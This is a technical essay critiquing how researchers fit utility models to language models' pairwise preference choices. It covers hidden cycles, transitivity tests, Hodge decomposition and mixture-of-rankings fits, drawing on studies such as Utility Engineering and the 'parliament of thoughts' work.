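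All three measures improve with general ability, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Across models, MMLU scores correlate at 0.76 with the accuracy of the fit, 0.87 with confidence and −0.79 with the logarithm of the cycle probability.

Other researchers have adopted the method. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) asked GPT-5.1 to compare all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios ten times each, and reported 99.78% transitivity and 92.79% accuracy. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Thurstone model to preferences over 500 items to measure how much a kind of fine-tuning damages a model's preferences.

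### From a good fit to a utility function

Mazeika and colleagues write that a good fit indicates coherent preferences that "reflect an underlying order over the outcome set". They go on to say that the models develop "emergent utility functions", and the AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, published by the organisation where most of the team work, uses the same phrase. The argument runs like this:

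1. A utility model predicts the choices well.
2. It would predict them badly if the choices were incoherent.
3. So the choices are coherent, and the system has a utility function.

The evidence for the first premise is good, at least for pairs chosen at random. To support the second, the NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper adds an argument, absent from the February 2025 version, that random comparisons are very unlikely to produce a good fit over a large set of outcomes, because approximate transitivity rarely arises by chance. A good fit can therefore distinguish random data from data that come from a utility function.

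This is right about random data, as the baseline in the table confirms, but it compares only two possibilities and omits most of the interesting ones. Choices can follow a clear order over most pairs and form cycles among the rest. A utility model can predict such choices well even though they are partly incoherent, so the second premise is false. Choices can also follow a perfect ranking that a given utility model cannot represent. These choices are coherent, but the fitted order can still be wrong.

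A utility function describes a set of preferences exactly when they are complete and transitive. This is the theorem proved earlier for weak stochastic transitivity, and the conference version cites it. If 2.5% of GPT-4o's triples really are circular, that is about half a million of the 20.7 million triples that 500 outcomes form, so no utility function describes all of its majorities. Some of those cycles are surely noise, because each majority comes from 20 answers. Even if there were no cycles, the theorem would show only that some utility function describes the choices, not that the model contains one and consults it. The conference version's wording is slightly softer on this point, since it drops "genuine" from the phrase "genuine internal utilities" at the end of the February version.

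### A cycle that the fit reports as indifference

Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 0.6. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts 0.5 for every pair.

To see how bad this fit is, we can use the *log loss*, which is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the answer that occurred. It is measured in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Predicting 0.5 every time costs ln 2, or 0.693 nats per choice. No model can beat the true probabilities, and these cost

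−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.673.

The misfit is therefore 0.02 nats per choice, but the choices contain a majority cycle, which a vote over enough samples will reproduce. Anyone who looks only at the loss would miss the cycle and conclude that the chooser is close to indifferent and that the model has captured this.

A Thurstone model with free variances does slightly better. It gives one option, say a, a large variance, so that a is close to even against both of the others, and it uses the means of b and c to reproduce the 0.6 between them. If a has ten times the spread of b and c, the best fit predicts 0.584 for b over c and 0.494 for both a over b and c over a, with a loss of 0.688. The loss falls towards 0.686 as the spread of a grows, which would remove a third of the misfit.

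The means in this fit rank b first, a second and c third. This ranking agrees with only one of the three majorities, since the language model usually picks a over b and c over a. Rotating the letters gives two more solutions with the same loss, ranked c, b, a and a, c, b. The free variances therefore improve the fit and produce a definite ranking, but because the cycle is symmetric, only sampling noise or the starting point of the computation can determine which of the three rankings results.

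When each option in a cycle is chosen over the next with probability 0.9, Bradley–Terry still predicts 0.5 for every pair. The misfit is obvious from the log loss, which is 0.693 when the lowest possible is 0.325. But the fitted scores are identical to those of an indifferent chooser, so a researcher who reports them without the loss will describe a system that picks one side nine times out of ten as having no preference.

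This matters for how Nutter and colleagues use the method. They measure μ-decisiveness, the average of |2P − 1| over all pairs, where P is the *fitted* probability of choosing one item over the other. Multiplied by 100, it runs from 0 for a model that the fit treats as indifferent to 100 for one that it treats as always certain. They study fine-tuning that teaches a model false beliefs by training it on invented documents. When they applied it directly to a finished chat model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, μ-decisiveness fell from 65.3 to 33.4. When they trained the same change on the earlier base model and then added it to the chat model, it fell only to 44.5. For Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, it fell from 84.8 to 41.6 with the direct method and to 73.3 with the base-model method.

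These drops are large, and the comparison between the two training methods holds whatever causes them. But the measure doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model became less certain, more biased towards one label, or more circular in its choices. In a cycle where each option beats the next with probability 0.9, the observed probabilities have a decisiveness of 80, but a Bradley–Terry fit would have a decisiveness of 0. Computing the same average on the observed probabilities would help to separate the three explanations, because only cycles and other misfits make the fitted figure fall far below the observed one.

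### A ranking that the fit gets wrong

The choice probabilities p(a,b) = 0.55, p(a,c) = 0.56 and p(b,c) = 0.95 do form a ranking by majority, with a first, b second and c third, and they satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity. A chooser might produce them if b were $1,000, c were $900 and a were a painting that is hard to weigh against money.

The Bradley–Terry model puts b first. When every pair has the same number of answers, the best fit is the one in which each option's predicted total of wins equals its observed total. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted total, because it does better against every third option and wins their own contest more than half the time. The scores must therefore follow the totals, which are 1.40 for b, 1.11 for a and 0.49 for c. The table compares the data with the two fits:

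| Pair | Observed | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone, unequal spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| a over c | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| b over c | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

The unequal-variance model reproduces the data with means of 13.9, 2.3 and 0 for a, b and c, a spread of 92 for a, and a spread of 1 for each of the others. An exact fit is expected, because with three options the model has four free parameters and the data contain only three numbers. The model ranks a first, as the majorities do. A Thurstone model with equal variances ranks b first, as Bradley–Terry does.

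Two researchers who fit the same answers can therefore report opposite favorites, depending on whether they let the spreads vary. Letting them vary is the better choice, and Mazeika and colleagues did so, but the fitted means still need careful interpretation. If an outcome has a mean of 13.9 and a spread of 92, the system hardly ranks it against the others, and its mean rests on two probabilities close to 0.5. The high mean therefore doesn't show that the system values the outcome highly in any ordinary sense. Even with free spreads, Thurstone models can't fit every ranking, and none fits Bob's adviser.

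When the data violate the model, how often each pair is compared also affects the ranking. Suppose the researcher collects four times as many answers about a and b as about each of the other two pairs. The Bradley–Terry model now narrowly ranks a first, even though the choice probabilities have not changed, because the extra answers give that pair more weight in the fit. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, the design would affect only the precision of the scores, but here it determines the order. The adaptive procedure in *Utility Engineering* concentrates its questions on outcomes with similar fitted means, so it could have a similar effect wherever the Thurstone model is wrong.

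### Easy pairs raise the accuracy

When pairs are sampled at random from several hundred outcomes, most are easy. For example, any sensible chooser would prefer a kayak to an asteroid strike. A utility model predicts these easy choices correctly whether or not the choices between outcomes of similar value are consistent.

In an extreme case, thirty options fall into ten groups of three. An option from a higher group beats one from a lower group 99% of the time, and the three options within each group form a cycle in which each beats the next 90% of the time. Of the 435 pairs, only 30 lie inside a group. A ranking that orders the groups correctly gets all 405 pairs between groups right, and one or two of the three pairs in each group, so its accuracy is between 95.4% and 97.7%. Average confidence is about 98%, and only ten of the 4,060 triples (0.25%) are circular.

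By all three measures in the table above, this chooser looks more coherent than GPT-4o. Yet each of its options belongs to a firm majority cycle at 0.9, so majority voting can't identify a best option. Testing on held-out pairs doesn't reveal the cycles, because the fit learns which group an option belongs to from other pairs and predicts the unseen easy pairs just as well.

Cycle counts are also insensitive to errors between closely ranked options. Reversing one pair in a complete ranking creates one circular triple for each option between the two. Reversing two neighbors creates none, since the result is another ranking, while reversing two options 200 places apart creates 199. The share of circular triples therefore mostly reflects errors between distant options, which are the least likely errors.

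A set of options can include many easy pairs by design. Autenrieth wrote three versions of each of 48 teaching principles, one that embodies the principle, one neutral and one that contradicts it. Two thirds of his pairs compare versions of different kinds. Consider a chooser that always ranks embodying versions above neutral ones and neutral ones above contradicting ones, but settles each pair within a kind by a single coin toss and sticks to the result. It would score 97.3% on transitivity, because only triples within one kind can be circular. Those make up 10.6% of all triples, and a quarter of them would be circular. A ranking could predict at least 84% of this chooser's choices.

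Even if all of GPT-5.1's circular triples fell within a kind, only about 2% of within-kind triples would be circular, compared with 25% for the coin-tosser. So its choices probably have an order inside the kinds as well. Comparing its 99.78% with 97.3% is a fairer measure of this order than comparing it with the 75% that random answers would produce. Autenrieth's accuracy of 92.79% also compares the fitted model with the observed preferences, and his account of the method mentions no held-out pairs.

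Some of the boldest results in *Utility Engineering* depend on close pairs. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They fit a curve of the form a ln N + b to the utilities of N lives in each country, then find the quantities at which the two utilities are equal and the model is, by definition, indifferent. An exchange rate is therefore a claim about pairs near an even split. An accuracy of 92% on random pairs is weak evidence that the fit is right for these pairs, and the bias towards one label affects them most.

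Because the curves are logarithmic, small errors in their heights also become large errors in the exchange rate. If both curves have slope a = 0.2, a gap of 0.46 between their heights b gives an exchange rate of about ten, while a gap of 0.23 gives about three. For GPT-4o, the team dropped items whose curves fitted poorly, which guards against the worst cases, but a curve that fits well can still be a little too high.

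### Checks that can expose a cycle

The simplest improvement is to report accuracy by margin, grouping the held-out pairs into bands by the gap between their fitted utilities and giving a figure for each band instead of one overall. For the thirty options in ten groups, accuracy would be 100% for the wide gaps and somewhere between a third and two thirds for the narrowest, so the poor predictions on close pairs would be obvious.

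The narrow bands need more samples because the observed winner may not be the true favorite. When the true probability is 0.6, the true favorite leads in only 76% of sets of 20 answers and ties in another 12%, so even a perfect model would miss many such pairs. Part of the 8% that Utility Engineering's fit got wrong for GPT-4o must also be noise of this kind, which counts in the paper's favor.

A researcher can also compare the fit with a model that has one free parameter for every pair. That model reproduces the observed shares exactly, so it shows how well any model could have done. If a pair has n answers, an observed share x and a fitted probability q, the *deviance* is

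D = 2 Σ n [x ln(x/q) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − q))],

where the sum runs over the pairs. If the utility model is true and n is large, D should be close to the number of pairs minus the number of free parameters. For 8,965 pairs and a Thurstone model with 998 free parameters, that is 7,967. With 20 answers per pair and many shares at 0 or 1, this rule of thumb isn't reliable. A better yardstick comes from simulating answers from the fitted model, refitting, and recording how large D becomes when the model is true.

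A deviance test on a single triple has little power against a mild cycle. For the cycle at 0.6 with 20 answers per pair, a test at the 5% level detects the Bradley–Terry misfit only about a third of the time, and reaching 80% power takes about 65 answers per pair. Small misfits add up over thousands of pairs, so a large study can detect them. At that size, however, the test will reject almost any simple model, and the researcher needs to know what kind of misfit caused the rejection.

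The Hodge method splits the choices into a part that follows a ranking and a part that runs in circles. Xiaoye Jiang, Lek-Heng Lim, Yuan Yao and Yinyu Ye introduced it to ranking problems in 2011, in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*. When a researcher has data on every pair, it takes three steps:

1. Turn each choice probability into log-odds, Y(a,b) = ln(p(a,b)/p(b,a)).
2. Give each option a score s(a), the sum of its log-odds against all the others divided by the number of options.
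3. Subtract s(a) − s(b) from each Y(a,b). What remains is the cyclic part.

The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the original log-odds, so the cyclic part has a definite share of the total. With three options, the remainder is the same for each pair as one goes round the triangle, namely a third of Y(a,b) + Y(b,c) + Y(c,a). It is zero exactly when Luce's product rule holds. The table applies the method to four triples, together with the loss of the Bradley–Terry fit and the lowest possible loss:

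| p(a,b), p(b,c), p(a,c) | Majorities | Bradley–Terry order | Bradley–Terry loss | Lowest possible loss | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | cycle | all equal | 0.693 | 0.673 | 100% |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | cycle | all equal | 0.693 | 0.325 | 100% |
| 0.55, 0.95, 0.56 | a, b, c | b, a, c | 0.592 | 0.524 | 32% |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | a, b, c | a, b, c | 0.444 | 0.442 | 1.3% |

In the top and third rows, the utility fit's loss is 0.068 nats above the lowest possible loss for the choices that form a ranking, but only 0.020 nats above it for the mild cycle. A rule that took the better fit to indicate the more coherent chooser would therefore wrongly pick the mild cycle.

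The Hodge method detects both cycles, while the loss alone does not. But its cyclic part measures any departure from the Bradley–Terry model, and this can be large even when the majorities are transitive. In the third row it is 32%, almost what pure noise would give. If the log-odds are pure noise, drawn independently from one normal distribution centred on zero, the scores capture on average 2/n of the total for n options, so the cyclic share is a third for three options, 80% for ten and 99.6% for 500. A researcher therefore needs both the cyclic share and a count of the triples in which the majorities form a cycle.

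When all 20 of a language model's answers agree, the log-odds are infinite. Replacing the log-odds with p(a,b) − 1/2 avoids this and changes little in the third row, where the cyclic share becomes 31%. Missing pairs are a second problem. If the 8,965 pairs were a random selection, only about one triple in 2,700 would have data on all three of its pairs. The method still works on such a design, but some of the inconsistency may then lie in longer loops that contain no fully measured triangle. This inconsistency forms a separate third part of the split, and its size can't be used to infer anything about the unmeasured triples.

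The statisticians Rahul Singh and Ori Davidov study how to tell which cycles in such a remainder are real. They work with comparisons that produce a number, such as the margin of a win, and treat the problem as model selection. Their procedure selects a model between one that has only scores and one that allows every cycle, and with enough data it finds all the real cycles. This approach suits language models better than most choosers, because a researcher who can read the logits can get a numerical margin for every question without sampling.

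Any of these checks needs fewer answers if it focuses on options that the fit ranks close together. Among 500 ranked outcomes, 997 pairs are one or two places apart, and they contain every triple of consecutive outcomes. By the bound from the section on voting, identifying the majority choice in all these pairs takes 496 samples per pair if every margin is at least 0.1 and the researcher accepts a 5% risk of any error. That is about 495,000 answers, less than three times the 179,300 that Mazeika and colleagues collected for each model. This check would not find every cycle, but it would cover the outcomes among which cycles are likely.

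### The case for the fit

The fits in *Utility Engineering* are still informative. For GPT-4o, one thousand numbers estimated from 7% of the pairs predicted the winner in 92% of randomly chosen pairs that were not used in the fit. A chooser whose answers depended mainly on the wording of each pair would not be so predictable. The utilities are useful for predicting which of two outcomes from the list the model will pick, though they are least useful when the choice is close.

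The scores also predict behavior in other formats. Mazeika and colleagues compared a lottery's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes, and the two were closer in more capable models. Fitting utilities to pairwise choices does not guarantee this. They also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether its answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models gave that answer more than 60% of the time, while Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did so 36.6% of the time.

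The team then varied the questions for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating them into six other languages, changing the punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and placing them inside long software-engineering logs. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, which is good evidence that the broad order doesn't depend on the wording. Like overall accuracy, though, a correlation across 500 outcomes mostly reflects the differences between very good and very bad ones. The near-perfect correlations between temperatures are weaker evidence. For a one-token answer, changing the temperature rescales every logit gap by the same factor, so the order of the utilities should hardly change, whatever the source of the choices.

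The most direct evidence that a system *has* a utility function comes from inside the network. The team trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal activations, to predict the mean and variance of each outcome. The probe receives the activations for one outcome at a time, so its predictions can't depend on the rival option. In the smallest of the three Llama models shown, with 1 billion parameters, the probe predicted choices barely better than chance. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it predicted them nearly as well as the ordinary fit.

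How much the probe result adds depends on how the data were split. Even the 1-billion-parameter model has 2,048 activations at each layer, more than the number of outcomes, so a weighted sum of them could reproduce almost any list of 500 scores. If the test withheld pairs but not outcomes, a probe could have memorised a score for each outcome. The probe failed on the smallest model, which suggests that something limited this memorisation, but the paper doesn't report a test on outcomes excluded from the probe's training. That test would be the natural next step. Success would show that the network computes something like a value from the description alone, although this could be as simple as how pleasant the description sounds.

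Like the fit it imitates, a probe of this kind assigns one score to each outcome, so it can't represent a cycle. It would give equal scores to three outcomes that beat one another in a circle. If the network also computes something about the pair, such as which feature stands out in a comparison, only activations taken while the model processes both options could reveal it.

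## One noisy ranking or several

Chawla and colleagues think that language models switch between different rankings, which a single score per option cannot describe. In their view, which they call the "parliament of thoughts", each answer comes from one of several internally consistent perspectives that the model absorbed in training. To support this, they show that models violate strong stochastic transitivity by more than sampling noise can explain, and that a mixture of rankings often predicts the choices better than one ranking does. Each of these results supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw.

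### The experiment

Chawla and colleagues tested seven models with public weights: two versions of Google's Gemma, two of Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, DeepSeek-R1 14B and OLMo 3 7B from the Allen Institute for AI. They gave each model four tasks with 50 items each, which makes 1,225 pairs per task. Two tasks call for judgment. The model chooses the funnier of two jokes in one, and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice in the other, which uses dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected human answers to such questions. The remaining two tasks have correct answers. The model chooses which of two American cities has more people in one, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life in the other.

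Each pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings, which combined two phrasings of the question with either a role for the model (such as professional comedian) or no role. The model answered M times in each of these eight conditions, but the paper does not give the value of M. Some models reasoned in writing first, and only the final answer counted for those models. Random letters labelled the two options.

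### Measuring violations of strong transitivity

The team puts the options in order of Borda score and looks at every triple. If a has the highest score of the three and c the lowest, the *deficit* of the triple is

max( max(p(a,b), p(b,c)) − p(a,c), 0 ).

The deficit is the amount by which p(a,c) falls short of what strong transitivity requires. For Bob's adviser, p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both 0.9 and p(a,c) is 0.7, so the deficit is 0.2. The test statistic is the average deficit over all 19,600 triples.

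Sampling noise alone makes this average positive, so the team compares it with the average for a simulated chooser that has one ranking:

1. They fit a curve that gives p(a,b) from the difference between the Borda scores of a and b. The curve can have any shape, as long as it never falls and equals 1/2 at a difference of zero.
2. They simulate 1,000 new sets of answers from the curve, with as many answers per pair as the real data have.
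3. They compute the average deficit of each simulated set and count how many reach the observed value.

Borda scores only approximate the unknown utilities. For a Bradley–Terry chooser whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, an option that scores 1 higher than another is chosen over it with probability 0.73 anywhere in the range. But the two options' Borda scores differ by about 0.10 in the middle of the range and 0.06 at the top, so the curve cannot fit both cases exactly. This does limited harm, because the simulated chooser still obeys strong transitivity and the misfit affects only how noisy its answers are.

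Nearly every combination of model and task failed the test. The team then repeated it within each of the eight conditions, so that pooling wordings or orders could not cause the violations. The observed deficit still exceeded the simulated one in every condition, and every test was significant at the 5% level. The median excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 0.092 for OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine. An excess of 0.0002 is too small to matter in practice, so the significance tests mainly reflect how much data the study had.

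### What the violations rule out

Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true under their definition, which requires each option's noise to be drawn independently from the same distribution. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) uses the same condition. The claim is false for general random utility models, which can produce majority cycles. The mixture that Chawla and colleagues propose is one of these general models.

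The violations of strong transitivity are therefore consistent with many single-utility models. Chawla and colleagues include the Thurstone model fitted by Mazeika and colleagues among those they reject, but that model has unequal variances and so guarantees only moderate transitivity. The same is true of He and Natenzon's model of utilities and distances, and *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) treats models with identically distributed noise as special cases of it. A failure of strong transitivity may mean only that some pairs are harder to compare than others. Chawla and colleagues partly acknowledge this by listing correlated noise among the things their method cannot distinguish from several rankings.

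The deficit also says little about whether voting will produce a ranking. These three triples all have a deficit of 0.2, provided that the Borda scores over all 50 options put them in the order a, b, c:

| p(a,b) | p(b,c) | p(a,c) | Strongest grade satisfied | Majority relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | moderate | a, b, c |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | weak | a, b, c |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | none | cycle |

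If comparisons with the other 47 options instead place the last triple in the order c, b, a, its deficit is zero, because the formula does not require the higher-placed option to win its majority. The same cycle can therefore count fully or not at all, depending on those comparisons.

Chawla and colleagues adapted their simulated chooser from work by the statisticians Singh and Davidov. Their *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) mixes a ranking of three items with a cycle among them and varies the weights. When the ranking's weight is more than twice the cycle's, strong transitivity holds. When it is less than half the cycle's, the majorities form a cycle. Between these limits, strong transitivity fails but the majorities still rank the items. Their later *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) concludes that choices that fail the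 single-score model are likely, but not certain, to be intransitive.

Anyone who plans to use majority voting needs to know whether the model's choices satisfy weak transitivity. Chawla and colleagues announce results for it in their appendix, but their table gives only strong transitivity and MST, which here stands for *multiplicative* stochastic transitivity (Luce's product rule), not moderate stochastic transitivity. GPT-OSS 20B ranked the athlete, the executive and the old woman in a cycle, so majority cycles do occur, but the paper does not report how common they are.

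### Noise that the test leaves out

When many options are nearly tied, the simulated chooser is slightly too orderly. Tied options get different Borda scores by chance, the curve is fitted as if those differences were real, and the simulation then adds new noise. A rough calculation for 50 exactly tied options puts the simulated deficit about 4% too low. That is comparable to the deficit's sampling error, so the test would reject a true single ranking too often. With ten answers per pair, though, the bias is only about 0.005. All but one of the reported median excesses lie between 0.011 and 0.092, so near-ties cannot explain most of them.

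Position bias is a more serious problem, because the check within fixed conditions does not remove it. In each condition, the option with the lower number in the list always comes first (or always second). Suppose a chooser has one fixed set of Bradley–Terry scores, 0 for a, 0.75 for b and 1.5 for c, and adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever option it reads first:

| Layout | p(a,b) | p(b,c) | p(a,c) | Majority relation |
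|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier letter first | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.38 | cycle |
| Earlier letter second | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 | c, b, a |
| Average of both | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.23 | c, b, a |

A single ranking combined with a constant bias toward the first option can produce a cycle when each pair is always shown in the same order. The main analysis removes this effect by averaging the two orders, but it also pools the four wordings, which may each bring out a different ranking. Averaging the two orders within a single wording would exclude both explanations, but the published table only reports the eight combinations of wording and order separately.

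The option letters may add noise of the same kind. Chawla and colleagues drew one pair of letters for each pair of items and used it in all eight conditions. If a model favors some letters over others, each pair of items gets its own random bias, which more samples in a fixed order won't average out. A model with this bias and no preference among the items would form cycles in about a quarter of triples. They say in their introduction that the results hold after controlling for label bias, but they explain in their appendix that they concentrated on wording and order instead.

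### The mixture model

In the second step, Chawla and colleagues fit a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Each component k has a weight π(k), a score θ(k,a) for every option a, and a probability α(k) of tossing a coin instead of consulting its scores. The coin toss is there because models sometimes decline to choose and say that they are picking at random. If σ is the logistic function, the choice probability is

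p(a,b) = Σ π(k) × [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × σ(θ(k,a) − θ(k,b)) ],

where the sum runs over at most five components. The fitting method starts from a prior that favors few components, so it can leave some of them nearly unused.

To summarise a fit, the team computes an *effective component count*, exp(−Σ π(k) ln π(k)). It equals 1 when one component has all the weight and 5 when five share it equally. The human answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas split into components of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives a count of about 2.6. The largest human component spares children and pregnant women, and the second spares doctors and executives. The models' counts vary widely:

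| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

An asterisk marks the four fits in which the computation converged poorly.

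These component counts do not match the violations. If several rankings caused the violations, a model with clear violations should need more than one component. On half-lives, OLMo 3 had a median excess deficit of 0.077, among the largest in the study, but its fit has a single component. DeepSeek-R1 had an excess of only 0.021 on the same task and a count of 4.08. Gemma 4 also fails the strong-transitivity test on the Moral Machine, with a count of 1.00. Part of the mismatch may come from position bias, which affects the violations in the fixed-order conditions but largely cancels in the pooled choice counts used to fit the mixture.

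A high count also does not mean that the components disagree. Two components with equal weights count as two even if they rank all 50 items identically and differ only in how decisive they are. Chawla and colleagues do find real disagreement in several cases, but it has to be checked component by component.

Denver is their clearest example. It is the 19th largest city in the United States, and DeepSeek-R1's largest component puts it 41st among the 50 cities. Two other components, with weights of 29% and 12%, put it third, almost level with New York. Of the triples that include Denver, 13.8% violate strong transitivity, against an average of 5.7% for the task. (The appendix gives a violation rate of 42% for the same model and task, without explaining the difference.)

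Suppose the model places Denver third in 41% of its answers and 41st in the rest, and orders any two other cities the same way 99% of the time. The city in fourth place then beats the one in 30th place 99% of the time, and each of them beats Denver 59% of the time. Strong transitivity fails by a large margin, 0.40, but the majorities still form a consistent ranking, which is wrong only in putting Denver 41st.

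A single ranking in which only Denver's place is uncertain also fits these numbers. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes misjudges Detroit too. If the two errors are independent, a mixture of complete rankings needs four components to describe them, one for each combination of right and wrong, although only two facts are in doubt. Whether the errors occur together affects only one of the 1,225 choice probabilities, the one for Denver against Detroit. Chawla and colleagues themselves describe the factual cases as structured confusion about particular items, which describes them better than a parliament of rankings does.

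### The prediction test

A model with more parameters generally fits the data better, so the team used five-fold cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model to four-fifths of the pairs and predicting the rest. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases, with or without the coin toss. Its advantage was largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine.

This is good evidence that one score per option is not enough for many of these models. It is weaker evidence for several rankings, because the mixture was compared only with single-score models. A Thurstone model with unequal variances could represent uncertainty about Denver directly, and for 50 options it has 98 free parameters, compared with 254 for the five-component mixture. If it predicted the held-out pairs equally well, the extra rankings would be unnecessary.

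On jokes and cities, the mixture fits several components to some models' choices, but they barely help to predict new choices. Five of the seven models have component counts above 1.6 on jokes, and OLMo 3 reaches 4.86 on cities. These counts conflict with the account of Chawla and colleagues, who say that the mixture wins exactly where the data have several components and that its advantage on jokes and cities is small because those fits have nearly one.

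### Can pairwise counts identify the components?

As earlier sections showed, very different sets of rankings can produce the same choice probabilities, so any particular set has to come partly from assumptions. With the coin toss in the model, there is a simple case in which one ranking and two rankings are indistinguishable. Suppose a chooser follows one set of scores in 90% of its answers and the exact reverse in the other 10%. If s is the probability that the first set picks a, the overall probability is

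0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s.

A chooser that uses only the first set of scores and answers by coin toss 20% of the time has the same choice probability on every pair as one that mixes the two opposed sets. No amount of data on separate pairs can distinguish the two, so the prior determines which one the fit reports.

Exact reversals are a special case, and the assumed form helps in general. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proved that the choice probabilities determine a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models on five or more items, except in a negligible set of cases. But their theorem covers two components without coin tosses, and it assumes that the choices come from such a mixture. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, also treats identifiability as more delicate for mixtures than for a single model.

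Chawla and colleagues had no general proof, so they tested whether their method could recover known mixtures from artificial data. It worked well with one to three components. With five, the recovered scores were less accurate and the coin-toss probabilities were too low. Recovery also failed when coin tosses dominated or when many components had similar scores. The team reports faithful recovery with up to four components, although it did not test four.

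The mixture model allows at most five components. DeepSeek-R1's count of 4.89 on the Moral Machine means that all five have nearly equal weight, which is where the method is least reliable, and the data may need more than five. The 95% interval, from 4.86 to 4.91, is valid only if the mixture model is correct. The artificial data also all came from that model. A better test would generate answers from one ranking with unequal variances, or with a letter bias, and see how many components the method finds.

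### Why the moral-vignette study points the other way

Wasson and colleagues tested the idea of several rankings directly. It described 13 of their 60 choice sets, while a single ranking described 36. The coin tosses cannot account for the difference. For pairs, a coin toss is the same as drawing one of all the possible rankings at random, and a Bradley–Terry component is also a mixture of rankings. Anything Chawla and colleagues' model can produce therefore passes Wasson and colleagues' test, however many components it has and however noisy they are, so the 47 sets that failed could not have come from such a model.

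The two studies used different standards, however. Wasson and colleagues tested whether a mixture could reproduce the probabilities exactly, apart from a small tolerance. Chawla and colleagues tested whether a mixture predicted better than a single score per option, which a mixture that narrowly fails the first test can still do.

Pooling probably matters as well, since averaging was enough to make most of Wasson and colleagues' models pass the mixture test. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to total counts over four wordings and two orders. If a model ranks jokes differently when it plays a comedian than when it does not, the fit may find one component for each of these two prompts. The model would then have a single ranking under each prompt, and a builder who uses a fixed prompt would see only one. Fitting the mixture separately to each wording, with both orders included, would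 show whether this happens.

The models also differ in whether they reason before answering. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off and read the first token, while some of Chawla and colleagues' models reasoned first. Different lines of reasoning could produce different rankings from the same prompt, and the two models with the highest counts, DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo 3, both reason first. But Qwen 2.5 reaches 4.48 on half-lives without reasoning first, so reasoning is not the whole explanation.

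### What follows for a builder

If a model has one noisy ranking, the majority answer estimates that ranking, and a builder should take extra samples on the close pairs. When the noise comes from a few items, as with Denver, more samples will not help, and the builder should give the model the missing fact.

If a model has several rankings, a majority vote returns the answer with the most combined weight on each question and hides the minority. Suppose two rankings have weights of 70% and 30% and disagree on ten questions. The vote returns the first ranking's answer to all ten, as it would if the model had a single noisy ranking and gave each of those answers 70% of the time. The two cases differ for users who ask all ten questions in one conversation. If the model keeps to one of its two rankings throughout a conversation, 30% of these users get the minority answer to every question, compared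 with about six in a million if the model has a single ranking with independent noise.

Two models can also give similar answers after voting but have different component rankings. Chawla and colleagues found that Qwen 3.6 and GPT-OSS had similar overall rankings on the Moral Machine, although some of their components disagreed. For moral questions, a builder who believes the components are real has to choose which ranking the system should follow, and more sampling cannot settle that choice.

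Answers from separate contexts cannot show whether choices vary together, so deciding between the two accounts takes a different experiment. Chawla and colleagues suggest sorting the models' written reasoning by topic and checking whether the topics match the components. The copied-context experiment described earlier would test this more directly. If the reasoning that puts Denver third also shifts other cities in a consistent way, the components describe something the model does. If only Denver moves, one ranking with an uncertain item is enough.
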